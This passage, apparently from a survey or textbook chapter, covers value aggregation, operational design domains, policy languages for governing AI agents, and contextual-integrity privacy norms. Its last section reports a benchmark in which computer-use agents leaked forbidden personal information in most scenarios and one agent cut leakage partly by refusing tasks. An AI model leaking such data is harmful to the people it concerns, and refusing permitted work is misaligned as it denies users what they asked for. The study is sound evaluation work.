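Choosing the option with the highest minimum would select the alert, since the minimums are 0, 0 and 4. The drawback is that a program could no longer plan with a single combined reward for each step. Linear weights allow this because the total for a journey equals the sum of the totals for its segments, but minimums don't add up in this way. If one step scores (10, 0) and the next (0, 10), each has a minimum of 0, but together they score (10, 10), with a minimum of 10. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest neural networks as another alternative, but warn that these would make the results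 much harder to interpret.

### Priorities and arguments

Some models rank the values instead of weighting them. Under a strict priority order, the model compares options on the most important value and uses the others only to break ties. The driver who puts efficiency first takes the city route, however much fuel it uses. Ranking avoids having to decide how much fuel to trade for a minute saved. But exact ties are rare when scores are precise, so the lower values hardly ever matter. A priority order doesn't select the nurse alert either, because whichever value comes first, one of the extreme options is best for it.

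If the rule instead sets a threshold, so that safety must be at least 4 and autonomy should then be as high as possible, the robot alerts the nurse. Someone has to justify the 4, but stakeholders may find it easier to discuss a minimum level of safety than an exchange rate between safety and autonomy.

In 2003, the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon proposed a model that applies rankings to arguments instead of outcomes. Each argument promotes a value, and some arguments attack others. The model defines an "audience" as a ranking of the values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's.

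Suppose a resident has fallen and tells the robot not to call anyone. The argument "Call for help, because she may be injured" promotes safety, and "Do not call, because she refused" promotes autonomy. The two arguments attack each other. An audience that ranks safety first accepts the argument for calling, and one that ranks autonomy first accepts the argument from refusal. Now someone adds a factual argument: "She has hit her head and does not know where she is, so her refusal does not count." Bench-Capon lets factual arguments outrank all values, so if nobody can rebut this one, it defeats the argument from refusal for both audiences, and both accept the argument for calling.

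Unlike a weighted total, this separates disagreements that depend on people's values from those that facts can settle. It also preserves the reasons for a decision. But the basic model doesn't represent how much each value is at stake, so a minor risk to safety defeats a serious loss of autonomy if safety ranks higher. Montes and Sierra consider agents that reason about values in such ways easy to explain, but note that these agents need a lot of explicitly encoded information and that designers must have full access to their inner workings.

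### When stakeholders rank values differently

If stakeholders disagree about the ranking, they could vote on each pair of values. Suppose a nurse, a resident and a relative rank three values for a care robot:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | safety | autonomy | privacy |
| Resident | autonomy | privacy | safety |
| Relative | privacy | safety | autonomy |

The nurse and the relative prefer safety to autonomy, the nurse and the resident prefer autonomy to privacy, and the resident and the relative prefer privacy to safety. Each person has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If they vote on two values first and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

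A cleverer voting rule can't solve the problem entirely. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking. In its usual modern form, it has five conditions:

- **Unrestricted preferences:** the rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- **Consistent result:** the group ranking covers all the options and contains no cycles.
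- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Independence:** the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- **No dictator:** no single person's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow proved that if there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five conditions. His theorem, like later ones about measures of fairness, shows that requirements that each look reasonable can be impossible to meet together.

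Majority voting on pairs fails the second condition, as the cycle shows. Another method gives each person's first choice 2 points, their second choice 1 and their last choice 0. This never produces a cycle, but it violates independence. Suppose three people rank safety first, autonomy second and privacy last, and two rank autonomy first, privacy second and safety last. Autonomy wins with 7 points to safety's 6. If the two then move privacy to last place, safety wins with 8 points to autonomy's 7, although nobody has changed how they rank safety against autonomy.

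One response to Arrow's theorem is to relax the assumption that a rule uses only people's rankings. Preference scores between −1 and 1 also show how strongly people feel. Averaging these scores gives a consistent ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator, and the comparison between two options depends only on people's scores for those two. But averaging assumes that one person's 0.5 means the same as another's. The economist Amartya Sen showed that without such comparability, measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not avoid Arrow's result.

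If Ann rates a change +0.2 and Bob rates it −0.3, the average is slightly negative. If Ann rates it +0.8 instead, the average is positive, but she may be using a larger number to express the same feeling. She also has a reason to exaggerate once she knows how the scores will be used. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues will face this problem too if they extend their method from individuals to societies, and they note that combining people's value systems would require numerical scores instead of rankings.

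A second reply is to look for **restricted preferences**. Cycles can't arise among an odd number of people if the options lie on a line and each person likes options less the further they are from that person's favourite, in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed that the median person's favourite then beats every other option. The three values in the example don't fit on such a line, because each is somebody's last choice, and the middle one should never be last. More specific questions often fit. If the nurse, the resident and the relative want the robot to respect a refusal of help for one, two and four minutes respectively, two minutes wins. So it may be easier to agree on a setting than on a ranking of values. But this fails if, for example, someone thinks the robot should either call immediately or leave the person alone for a long time, and considers anything in between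 worse than either.

The third reply is **deliberation**. Discussion may lead people to agree on what the question is about, such as how long a refusal should count, even if they still want different answers. That agreement could be enough to put the options on a line. But discussion could have the opposite effect if the relative points out that the call would go to a stranger, which would make privacy an issue again. It also reflects only the views of those who take part, and no patient took part in the body sensor network case.

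## Describing the conditions in which a system may operate

People who agree on what a care robot should do must still decide where to use it. The set C, introduced earlier, contains the contexts for which designers must show that the requirement holds. Someone has to write down what C contains before anyone can check whether a particular ward belongs to it. Makers of automated vehicles have done the most work on describing such contexts, because a car that drives itself safely on a dry motorway may be dangerous on a snowy village street.

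The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated driving system is the set of conditions in which it is designed to operate. Under the definition from SAE, an engineering society, these conditions can include restrictions on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road or traffic. SAE grades automation from level 0 (none) to level 5, and only a level 5 vehicle, which could drive anywhere, would have an unlimited ODD.

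### Attributes, statements and sets

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that SAE leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined, and builds a definition from sets instead:

- An **attribute** is a feature such as road type. Its **data type** is the set of values it can take.
- The **operational domain** is the set of all combinations of values, or D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ for attributes with data types D₁ to Dₙ.
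- A **specification** consists of statements that each compare one attribute with a fixed value. "And" and "not" can join or negate them.
- The **operational design domain** is the subset of the operational domain that satisfies the specification.

Shakeri's example is a vehicle that may drive only on motorways without pedestrians and at limited speed:

| Words | Attribute and data type | Statement |
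|---|---|---|
| "on motorways" | A₁, road type: motorway, regional or rural | A₁ = motorway |
| "where pedestrians are prohibited" | A₂, pedestrian present: true or false | A₂ = false |
| "up to speed of 60 km/h" | A₃, speed: a real number | A₃ < 60 |

The first two attributes give 3 × 2 = 6 combinations, and the first two statements allow one of them. Adding speed makes both domains infinite, but three short statements still describe the ODD exactly.

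Two of the statements changed meaning in translation to formulas. "Up to 60" ordinarily includes 60, but the formula excludes a car travelling at exactly 60 km/h from the domain. Writing ≤ would fix that. The change to the pedestrian condition matters more. The original wording requires that pedestrians be prohibited from the road, whereas the formula requires that none be present. Suppose a driver is walking away from a breakdown on a motorway where pedestrians are prohibited. Under the original wording, an approaching car is still inside its domain, so its maker has to show that it can deal with her. Under the formula, the car has left its domain and the maker has guaranteed nothing.

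Shakeri leaves conditional statements to future work, but the grammar can already express simple ones. "In rain, drive below 40 km/h" becomes ¬(rain ∧ ¬(speed < 40)). The grammar can't express "the stopping distance must be shorter than the distance the camera can see", because each statement compares an attribute with a constant. It also can't express how long a condition has lasted.

### Lists of attributes and formats for them

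Companies can compare their domains only if they use the same attributes. The standard for this, ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), sets requirements for a hierarchy of attributes and for the format of a domain definition. In a slide presentation, Shakeri (2024) lists its three top headings as scenery, environmental conditions, and dynamic elements, which include traffic and the vehicle itself. The standard does not cover how to monitor the attributes. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is a guide to applying the standard.

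Software also needs a common file format. ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and toolmakers, released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD in April 2025 (ASAM, 2025). Engineers can use it to write a domain as a spreadsheet, in a language for driving scenarios, or in YAML, a plain-text format of indented names and values. They can also use it to translate between these forms.

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, propose describing operating conditions in Pkl, a configuration language that Apple developed. Their templates, based on ISO 34503, give each attribute a type and a range. In one example, the maximum speed limit is 30, so the software rejects a file with a limit of 31. This check catches errors in the description of a domain but doesn't establish whether a vehicle is inside it. Skoglund and colleagues judge that their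 proposal fully meets five of their eight criteria and partly meets the other three, which concern readability, the management of safety requirements and support for running tests.

Every format needs a convention for attributes that a specification omits. Shakeri assumes that the system can handle every value of an omitted attribute, which he calls the permissive assumption. The concept paper that ASAM published before the standard contrasts this with a restrictive mode, in which the domain contains only what is explicitly included. A blank specification allows everything in permissive mode, even lanes 1.5 metres wide, and nothing in restrictive mode.

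Skoglund and colleagues choose the restrictive approach, but their templates contain default values, so specification writers have to fill in only the attributes that have no default. A specification can therefore include a lane width of 2.7 metres that nobody considered. Neither convention helps with a condition that is missing from the list of attributes. If the list has no entry for smoke, even a restrictive specification can't exclude a smoke-filled road. ASAM's concept paper acknowledges that no list of attributes can be exhaustive.

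### A parking assistant, from text to verdict

Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, present a tool that translates a YAML description into a formula for a solver. Their example is a parking assistant with three groups of conditions:

- **Supported:** the parking space is more than 12 metres long and on a curve.
- **Unsupported:** the surface is a puddle or covered in snow, *and* the location is on the shoulder or partly on the vehicle's own lane.
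- **Permitted:** the supported conditions hold and the unsupported ones do not.

The tool turns these into the following formula, shown here with shorter names:

(length > 12 ∧ curve) ∧ ¬((puddle ∨ snow) ∧ (shoulder ∨ lane))

A second file describes the current situation: the space is 13 metres long, on a curve, covered in snow and on the shoulder. The tool adds these facts to the formula and uses the solver Z3 to check whether everything can be true together. The supported conditions hold, but the unsupported ones do too, so the part after "¬" is true and its negation is false. Z3 returns "unsat", meaning the situation is outside the domain.

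The result depends on the "and" between surface and location. For a long enough space on a curve:

| Surface | Location | With "and", as published | With "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| snow | shoulder | outside | outside |
| snow | elsewhere | inside | outside |
| dry | shoulder | inside | outside |
| dry | elsewhere | inside | inside |

As published, the rule lets the assistant park on snow anywhere except on the shoulder or partly on its own lane. The designers may have intended this, but someone who reads a list of unsupported surfaces and a list of unsupported locations could easily assume that an item on either list is enough to rule out parking. The solver cannot determine which meaning the designers intended.

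The data types also cause problems. The formula accepts any string as a surface, so it permits "ice" on the shoulder, and also "snow covered" if someone types a space instead of the rule's underscore. A closed list of surfaces, as in Shakeri's scheme, would catch the misspelling and make someone decide whether to permit ice. The length must be a whole number, so the formula cannot represent a space of 12.5 metres, even though such a space satisfies the text.

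Rafie and colleagues ran 145 unit tests comparing the tool's translations with the expected ones. Such tests can show that the tool translates "and" correctly, but not that the specification should have used "and". The researchers also checked between 10 and 5,000 situations against the parking domain and against a domain with 1,000 variables, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. They count six variables in the parking domain, although the published version has four. They also ran the tool on a carmaker's own specifications, which they could not publish.

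### When a reading is missing

If every value is known, a few simple comparisons give the same result as a solver. A solver becomes more useful when some values are unknown, but then the choice of query matters.

Suppose the surface sensor fails while the car is next to a 13-metre space on a curve and on the shoulder, leaving three facts in the description of the situation instead of four. Z3 looks for any surface that would make the formula true, finds "dry", and returns "sat". The tool would then report that the situation is inside the domain, even though the space may be covered in snow. If all the sensors failed, the tool would check only the formula. It uses the same query to check that a specification doesn't contradict itself, so a car with no working sensors would pass. Rafie and colleagues do not discuss missing readings.

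A satisfiability check asks whether *some* value of the unknown attribute would be acceptable. A safe monitor has to ask whether *all* possible values would be. The same solver can answer this if the monitor also asks it to find a violation. Let K be the known facts and P the formula for the permitted domain:

| Known facts (surface unknown) | Can K and P both hold? | Can K and ¬P both hold? | Verdict |
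|---|---|---|---|
| 13 m, curve, shoulder | yes | yes | undetermined |
| 13 m, curve, neither shoulder nor own lane | yes | no | inside |
| 11 m, curve, shoulder | no | yes | outside |

In the second row, the car doesn't need the surface sensor, because that location is allowed whatever the surface. ASAM's concept paper requires an ODD language to sort every situation, even an uncertain one, into "in" or "out". For safety, "undetermined" should count as "out", but a car that treats every gap in its data as an exit from its domain will often not park. Other information can narrow the possibilities. For example, a temperature of 15 °C would make snow implausible, though not a puddle.

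A missing reading is different from an attribute that the specification leaves out. Under the permissive assumption, leaving out smoke means the designers accept any amount of it. If the specification does limit smoke and the car has no smoke detector, the value is unknown and the monitor has to allow for every possible amount.

The same test covers measurement error, which Shakeri names as an open problem. If a speedometer may be wrong by up to 2 km/h, a reading of 59 means the true speed is between 57 and 61. Some of those speeds violate "below 60", so the monitor can confirm the condition only for readings below 58.

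A monitor may correctly detect that conditions are outside the system's operating domain, but too late for the driver to take over. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) describes a monitor that forecasts conditions some steps ahead and estimates the probability that they will be outside the domain. It issues a warning when the probability is moderate and a critical alert when it is higher. This gives the driver more time, but someone has to choose both thresholds, and the forecast may be wrong.

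### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Before the current standards existed, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues interviewed 13 people about how they defined operating conditions for automated driving (*Setting AI in context*, 2022). Seven worked for suppliers, four for carmakers, one for a research company and one for the Swedish Transport Administration.

The interviewees disagreed about where to begin. One described starting with a use case and then looking for the conditions in which it occurs. Another started with a limited ODD, worked out which use cases fitted it, and widened it as the team learned what the system could do. The interviewees reported that engineers often made assumptions about the context without recording them as assumptions, so the people who developed the functions could not tell them from facts. A typical assumption was that some measured quantity behaves linearly. Developers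 often had little part in defining the context, and the people who had defined it were not always told about changes discovered during development.

The phrase "good weather conditions" is imprecise. A formal language can help because it requires authors to choose a measure. One example in ASAM's concept paper defines heavy rain as having both a rate of more than 5 mm an hour and droplets more than 1 mm across. Everyone can apply that definition, but it excludes a downpour of fine droplets.

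The interviewees also had no accepted way to show that an ODD was complete. Some teams therefore started with a very narrow domain and widened it in small steps, which made development slow or the system overcautious. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) still treats listing every driving situation as impossible, and argues that an ODD needs more general models than the classification trees carmakers use to choose test cases.

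This small study of one industry shows what practitioners found difficult, but not how often undocumented assumptions led to failures. ISO 34503 and OpenODD have since provided the shared vocabulary and format that all the interviewees wanted, but they can't ensure that engineers write down their assumptions.

### From roads to hospital wards

Most interviewees considered SAE's definition incomplete. One omission they named was the driver's behaviour, such as whether the system can operate with a drunk or distracted driver. The driver's behaviour is a social condition, and a care robot depends on many more, such as how many nurses are on duty, whether they are trained, and who the residents are.

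In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes using operational design domains (ODDs) for AI systems in general. She argues that assessing the risks of a general-purpose model is intractable while its possible uses are unlimited, so assessors should first choose an application domain and then describe the conditions within it. The work is a position paper and does not provide a formal language for describing those conditions.

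Recent technical work outside driving has included aviation. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, note that experts often can't specify in advance how conditions such as weather and landing speed interact. They therefore derive the domain from recorded conditions. Each recorded point *i* gets a bell-shaped curve α*ᵢ*, which is 1 at that point and falls towards 0 further away. The curves combine into a single score for any condition *x*:

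α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α*ₙ*(*x*))

A condition is inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Suppose the recorded crosswinds are 10 and 14 knots, and the curve centred on each has a width (standard deviation) of 2 knots. A crosswind of 12 knots scores about 0.61 on each curve and 0.85 overall, while one of 18 knots scores 0.14 overall. With a threshold of 0.5, 12 knots is inside the domain and 18 knots is outside. If a condition known to be unacceptable scores too high, the method narrows the curves that contribute most to its score until the score is low enough.

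Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and one real aviation case. The method requires continuous numerical parameters, so it suits a measurement such as wind speed better than a category such as "trained" or "untrained". Someone must also decide which recorded conditions were acceptable. If a care home has always had one nurse for forty residents at night, and someone enters its records as examples of normal operation, the method will put that staffing level inside the domain.

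Even in aviation, the conditions people can understand may not be the ones a learned component depends on. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with landing by camera, points out that the limits of a whole system's operational design domain (ODD) do not always match the limits of the data relevant to its learned parts. Engineers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify the domain. Visibility could be good enough for an aircraft to land under its ODD while glare makes the runway unrecognisable to its neural network.

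None of the three top-level headings in ISO 34503 covers staffing, training or the make-up of a population. Shakeri likewise defines the operational domain as attributes of the physical surroundings, but his mathematics would work for any attribute with a data type. A specification for the care robot could require "at least one nurse for every 20 residents" and "everyone on the shift has completed the training". Checking these conditions is harder than writing them. The robot can't see how many nurses are available, so it would have to rely on the rota, which may still list a nurse who has gone home ill. A training record shows only that someone attended a course, perhaps two years ago. If the robot treats any condition it can't confirm as unmet, it may never run.

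Conditions on a population raise a further problem because they describe a group rather than any one situation. Suppose a robot mishears 2% of requests from residents without dementia and 20% of requests from those with it. In the home where the maker tested the robot, 10% of requests came from residents with dementia, so it misheard 3.8% overall. In a home where that share is 60%, it will mishear 12.8%, even though the maker tested it with both kinds of resident. An ODD could exclude the second home by limiting the share. But the robot would still mishear 20% of requests from residents with dementia in the first home, so a condition based on the average doesn't protect them. Checking the share also requires health data that residents may not want to disclose.

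Like other facts about people, staffing can change because of the robot. A manager who has bought one may decide that the night shift needs fewer nurses, which could take the home outside the ODD.

Finally, leaving the domain has different consequences for a medicine robot than for a car. A car can hand control to its driver or pull over. If a medicine robot stops at night because too few nurses are on duty, residents may miss their doses, and the remaining staff have more to do. The robot's specification therefore also has to cover what happens after it stops, including who brings the medicine.

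## Restrictions on what an AI system may be used for and may disclose

Restrictions on an AI system limit what people may use it for, what information it may disclose, and to whom. A care home with enough nurses and a fully trained night shift could still violate them by using its robot for something the maker ruled out, such as checking on staff through the camera. Most of these restrictions exist only as prose, in laws, contracts and licences.

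### Intended purpose, usage policies and licences

Many duties under the EU's AI Act depend on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The intended purpose helps determine whether a system counts as high-risk, and a company that changes it in a way that makes the system high-risk takes on a provider's duties. In effect, the provider's documents define C, the set of contexts for which somebody must show that the requirements hold.

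The intended purpose is therefore documented, but no document establishes what a particular user is trying to achieve. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, even the Act's documentation is difficult to automate, because it depends on legal judgement and on evidence scattered across models, datasets, logs and tools.

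Companies that sell access to AI models publish usage policies that list what customers may not do. Some entries are conditional. For example, a policy may allow medical advice only if a qualified professional reviews it. In the commitment notation introduced earlier, the customer is the debtor and the provider is the creditor.

Responsible-AI licences do something similar for models that anyone can download. The licence for BLOOM, a language model that the BigScience project released in 2022, forbids using it to interpret medical results or to spread verifiably false information in order to harm others. Whoever passes the model on must impose the same restrictions, so if *x* is bound by the licence and gives the model to *y*, then *y* is bound too.

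### What a program can observe

These documents mix limits on actions, users, information and purposes, and a program can check some of these much better than others:

| Limit on | Example | What a program can check | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | "The assistant may not issue prescriptions" | each attempt to use the prescription system | advice in a chat that amounts to a prescription |
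| User | "Only nurses on duty" | a login and the rota | a colleague using the nurse's login |
| Information | "No health data to employers" | labels on files and the recipient's address | what the recipient can infer from other data |
| Purpose | "Not for monitoring staff" | a purpose that the user declares | the user's actual purpose |

Checking users gets harder as the number of requests grows. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that a cloud company can identify the few large customers who train models on its computers, but that using models produces a large number of small requests, many of them generated by other programs. Monitoring each request also intrudes on users' privacy.

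Limits on information can fail even if every piece of information is labelled correctly. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of an assistant that schedules pet-care deliveries. No single delivery is sensitive, but together they can reveal when the home is empty.

### One restriction as a policy

Many organisations already control access to their software with policies written in authorisation languages, such as Rego, from the open-source Open Policy Agent, and Cedar, from Amazon. Before a program acts, it sends a request to an engine that applies the policy and returns a decision.

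Take the restriction "Staff may use the robot's recordings to look after a resident who has fallen, but not to monitor each other." A policy for it might read, in plain words:

- **Permit** a nurse on duty to view a recording if it shows a fall in the past 24 hours.
- **Default:** deny.

At 3 a.m., a nurse on duty asks to view a recording of a fall that happened an hour earlier. The request matches the permission, so the engine allows it. The next morning, the manager asks for the same recording. No rule covers managers, so the engine refuses by default. Default denial is useful because it excludes managers even if nobody thought of them when writing the policy, but it also excludes people who should have been included, such as an agency nurse whose name is missing from the rota.

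The policy does not mention monitoring. It uses a role and a recent fall as proxies for the purpose, so the engine refuses a manager who wants to find out why the resident fell and admits a nurse who only wants to see how a colleague handled it.

### Usage terms and Policy Cards

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a standard from the web consortium W3C, was designed for terms of use, which makes it a natural format for a licence. An ODRL policy lists permissions, prohibitions and duties for an asset, such as a dataset, and can attach conditions to them, including a purpose. But ODRL has no enforcement model, as Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) note in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, so a program can read in a policy that a dataset is for research only, but something else has to stop other uses.

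*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file, called a policy card, that accompanies a deployed AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by using other software. Each rule names a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect, which is to allow the action, deny it or escalate it to a human. The card also lists duties, temporary exceptions, records to keep and the standards each part is meant to satisfy.

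One example card governs an agent that makes bank payments. Slightly simplified, its three published rules are:

- **Allow** if the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.7, the device is trusted, there is no sanctions match, the payee is known and the amount is at most 2,000.
- **Escalate** if the risk score is at least 0.7, the device is not trusted, the location looks wrong, the payee's screening score is borderline, or the payee is new and the amount is at least 1,000.
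- **Deny** if the customer has failed identity checks, or there is a sanctions match, a suspected mule account or a sign of tampering.

A low-risk payment of 1,500 to a known payee matches the first rule, so the agent may make it. An otherwise identical payment of 2,500 matches none of the three rules. The agent would refuse it if the default were denial and make it if the default were permission. The published excerpt of the file format has no field for a default, so the outcome depends on the software that reads the card. The bank may want the payment escalated, but that would require another rule.

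Rules can also overlap. In a second card, for medical triage, the assistant may suggest a routine category if vital signs are present, the risk is below 0.6, its confidence is at least 0.8 and there is no red flag. Another rule requires escalation for anyone aged 65 or over with chest pain. A 70-year-old with chest pain and a low risk score can match both rules, and neither has priority.

Mavračić supplies a validator that checks dates, permitted values and links between sections, and reports that the example cards pass it. None of the listed checks detects requests that match no rule or more than one, although a solver of the kind used for SLEEC rules could find both. Mavračić reports no results from a running agent.

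### Duties, waivers and priorities for agents

Joshi and colleagues argue that rules for AI agents in companies must do more than permit or deny actions. For example, a rule might allow an agent to install software on a company's machines but require someone to inform the head of security afterwards. Their system, AgenticRei, uses the deontic notions of permission, prohibition and obligation, and adds dispensation, which waives an obligation. It also lets the people writing the rules rank one above another.

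The system intercepts each action before the agent carries it out and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource. An engine outside the language model then permits the action, prohibits it or denies it by default. If a permitted action brings a duty, the engine registers the duty with a deadline and notifies the agent. The agent can't carry out a forbidden action, whatever its reasoning. Fulfilling a duty depends on the agent's later behaviour, so the system can only track the deadline and raise an alarm.

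Rules can also refer to classes. If a policy forbids reading health information and someone later adds genetic test results as a subclass, the ban covers them automatically. Under default denial, an unlisted type of record is protected unless a broader permission covers it, although Joshi and colleagues say that in Rego or Cedar it would remain unprotected until someone noticed. They show that Rego and Cedar have no built-in construct for duties. They call duties inexpressible in such languages, but they also describe how an author could build one from separate rules. They are comparing these languages with a rival they designed themselves.

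Their most complete example governs a payments agent. It is meant to stop the agent from making high-value payments on its own authority, so that anyone who raises the limit has to change the policy openly. The published policy contains one prohibition, on high-value payments, and one permission, for payments with the treasury's approval. The permission has priority, and the default is denial. This produces the following decisions:

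| Payment | Without approval | With approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | denied by default | permitted, with a duty to file a report |
| High-value | prohibited | permitted, with a duty to file a report |

The agent can't make even the smallest payment on its own, because the policy doesn't permit it. The limit for "high-value" has no effect, since the decision depends only on approval. The duty to report covers every approved payment, although the accompanying text restricts it to those above a reporting threshold. The policy needs a permission for ordinary payments and a threshold condition on the duty to report. A check for over-restrictiveness would have revealed the missing permission if someone had listed ordinary payments among the agent's purposes. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their system lacks such analysis.

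Tests of the prototype measured only its speed. Each decision took less than 10 milliseconds on a single machine, fast enough to check every action. The prototype simulated credential verification and was not tested with agents doing real work.

### Contextual integrity

Access rules specify who may open a file, but many restrictions on disclosure depend on more than that. For the e-health app, for example, one conception of privacy was that data should flow only in ways that fit the social setting. This is the core idea of contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum.

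Contextual integrity describes an information flow with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information flows). In an example from *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Benthall and Cummings, 2024), a primary care physician may send a patient's medical record to a specialist when the patient requests a referral, and that request is the transmission principle. Benthall and Cummings stress that, under this theory, the absence of a flow can also violate privacy. This would happen if patients couldn't tell their doctors about their health, because that would defeat the purpose of health care.

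Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, turned parts of the theory into temporal logic, which can refer to past and future events. They distinguish norms that permit a flow from norms that forbid one. Their condition is, in outline:

always, for every message that carries information of type *t* about a subject: (P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ …) ∧ (N₁ ∧ N₂ ∧ …)

Each P is a permitting norm and each N is a forbidding norm. At least one permitting norm must allow the flow, and the flow must break no forbidding norm. If there are no permitting norms, nothing may flow, so flows are denied by default.

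For a hospital, the norms might be:

- **P₁:** the sender is a physician ∧ the subject is her patient ∧ the recipient is the patient's relative ∧ *t* is health information ∧ there is an emergency
- **N₁:** *t* is psychotherapy notes → (the patient has not withdrawn consent *since* giving it)

The word "since" is a temporal operator that lets the logic express conditions that depend on history. Here it requires that the patient gave consent at some point and has not withdrawn it. Other temporal operators can express future duties, such as notifying the patient within a month. Barth and colleagues report that their model captures many privacy notions found in US laws on health, children's and financial data.

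*AI for Privacy*, a set of lecture slides by Kafalı (2017), gives the norm that physicians should not disclose patient information to outsiders, and a variation that lets them inform family members in emergencies. If both norms apply in the same context and relatives count as outsiders, a physician who calls a patient's daughter after an accident satisfies the permission but still breaks the ban. The exception has to be written into the ban, because this formula, unlike defeasible deontic logic, has no priorities between norms.

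A simpler formula appears in Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), *Context Reasoner*. A flow complies if, for every combination of subject, sender, recipient and information type in it, at least one transmission principle *p* is true:

∃*p*: *p*(subject, sender, recipient, type) = true

Suppose a physician sends a patient's psychotherapy notes to his daughter during an emergency, and he has never agreed to this. P₁ holds but N₁ fails, so Barth and colleagues' condition rules the flow out. If P₁ is the only principle in the simpler formula, the flow complies. Adding the ban as a second principle makes things worse:

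| Flow | Barth and colleagues, with P₁ and N₁ | One principle suffices: P₁ only | One principle suffices: P₁ or N₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test to daughter, emergency | complies | complies | complies |
| Psychotherapy notes to daughter, emergency, no consent | violates | complies | complies |
| Blood test to a newspaper | violates | violates | complies |

The last column allows the newspaper to receive the blood test because N₁ is a conditional about psychotherapy notes. A blood test is not a psychotherapy note, so N₁ is true, and one true principle is enough to permit the disclosure. To express the ban safely, authors would have to include it in every principle that permits disclosure. The simpler formula also gives *p* no access to past events, so *p* gives the same answer before and after a patient withdraws consent unless one of its four inputs encodes the history.

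These flaws didn't affect Hu and colleagues' experiment, because they used the formula only to explain the theory. They trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on privacy and AI cases, first to imitate a larger model's reasoning, and then with rewards when its verdict (permitted, prohibited or not applicable) matched the recorded one. Its average accuracy on new cases rose from 79.7% before this training to 88.3% after it. Much of that gain came from the imitation. The rewards added less than one percentage point, and on the US health privacy cases the improvement they produced appears to be a single case out of about 43.

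### Who writes the norms

Barth and colleagues' logic takes the norms as given, and one way to get them is to ask people. *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues, 2016) translates users' privacy expectations into rules with the parameters of contextual integrity. It encodes these rules in Datalog, a logical language for querying databases, so that a program can check information flows against them. The rules reflect what people expect, which may differ from what the law requires or what they would accept on reflection.

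*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could write the rules for an assistant that retrieves documents for a clinic. A gate outside the model decides what the assistant may fetch. Each document is labelled with its sensitivity and the roles that may receive it. For sensitive documents, the person asking must also have an assigned relationship with the subject, so being a doctor is not enough to see a patient's sensitive files. The gate denies any request it can't affirmatively permit.

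When people wrote the labels, the gate made the right decision for all 2,520 combinations of 24 users and 105 invented documents. The same labels defined the right answers, so this shows that the software works as designed. When language models wrote the labels, they chose the correct sensitivity for 78% to 86% of documents, but one configuration got the list of permitted roles right for only 23%. Relabelling the same documents five times with identical instructions changed between 13 and 124 access decisions, depending on the model and its settings.

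The best configuration was 87.8% accurate on 214 information flows from court cases about US health privacy law, but it permitted 11 of the 20 prohibited flows. Thornton and colleagues conclude that models can describe what a document contains but should not decide who receives it. This fits the clinic results, where a document's text is good evidence of its sensitivity but often doesn't indicate which staff need to see it.

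### How well computer-use agents respect such norms

Computer-use agents operate a user's email, calendar and other applications. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 such agents on 117 invented scenarios. Each scenario contains a task, a recipient, items the agent must share and items it must not share. The forbidden items may appear next to the needed ones, the request may be vague, or the information may suit a different recipient. An agent counts as leaking if its output contains any forbidden item.

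On average, agents leaked in 67.9% of scenarios, and 12 of the 15 leaked in more than half. Being good at the task did not make an agent discreet:

| Agent | Shared everything required | Leaked | Refused | Leaked when it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

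The last column shows the leakage rate divided by the share of scenarios that the agent did not refuse. GPT-5.4 achieved much of its low leakage rate by refusing to act, so without this correction it looks almost as careful as Claude Opus 4.7.

An automated search generated the scenarios and kept those in which other models completed the task and leaked, so these percentages do not estimate how often agents leak in ordinary use. Goel and Gurevych therefore read the results as a ranking of agents under stress. They also tested two agents on 50 scenarios through a live interface. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced something, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. Many other runs hit the limit of 20 steps before the agent sent anything.

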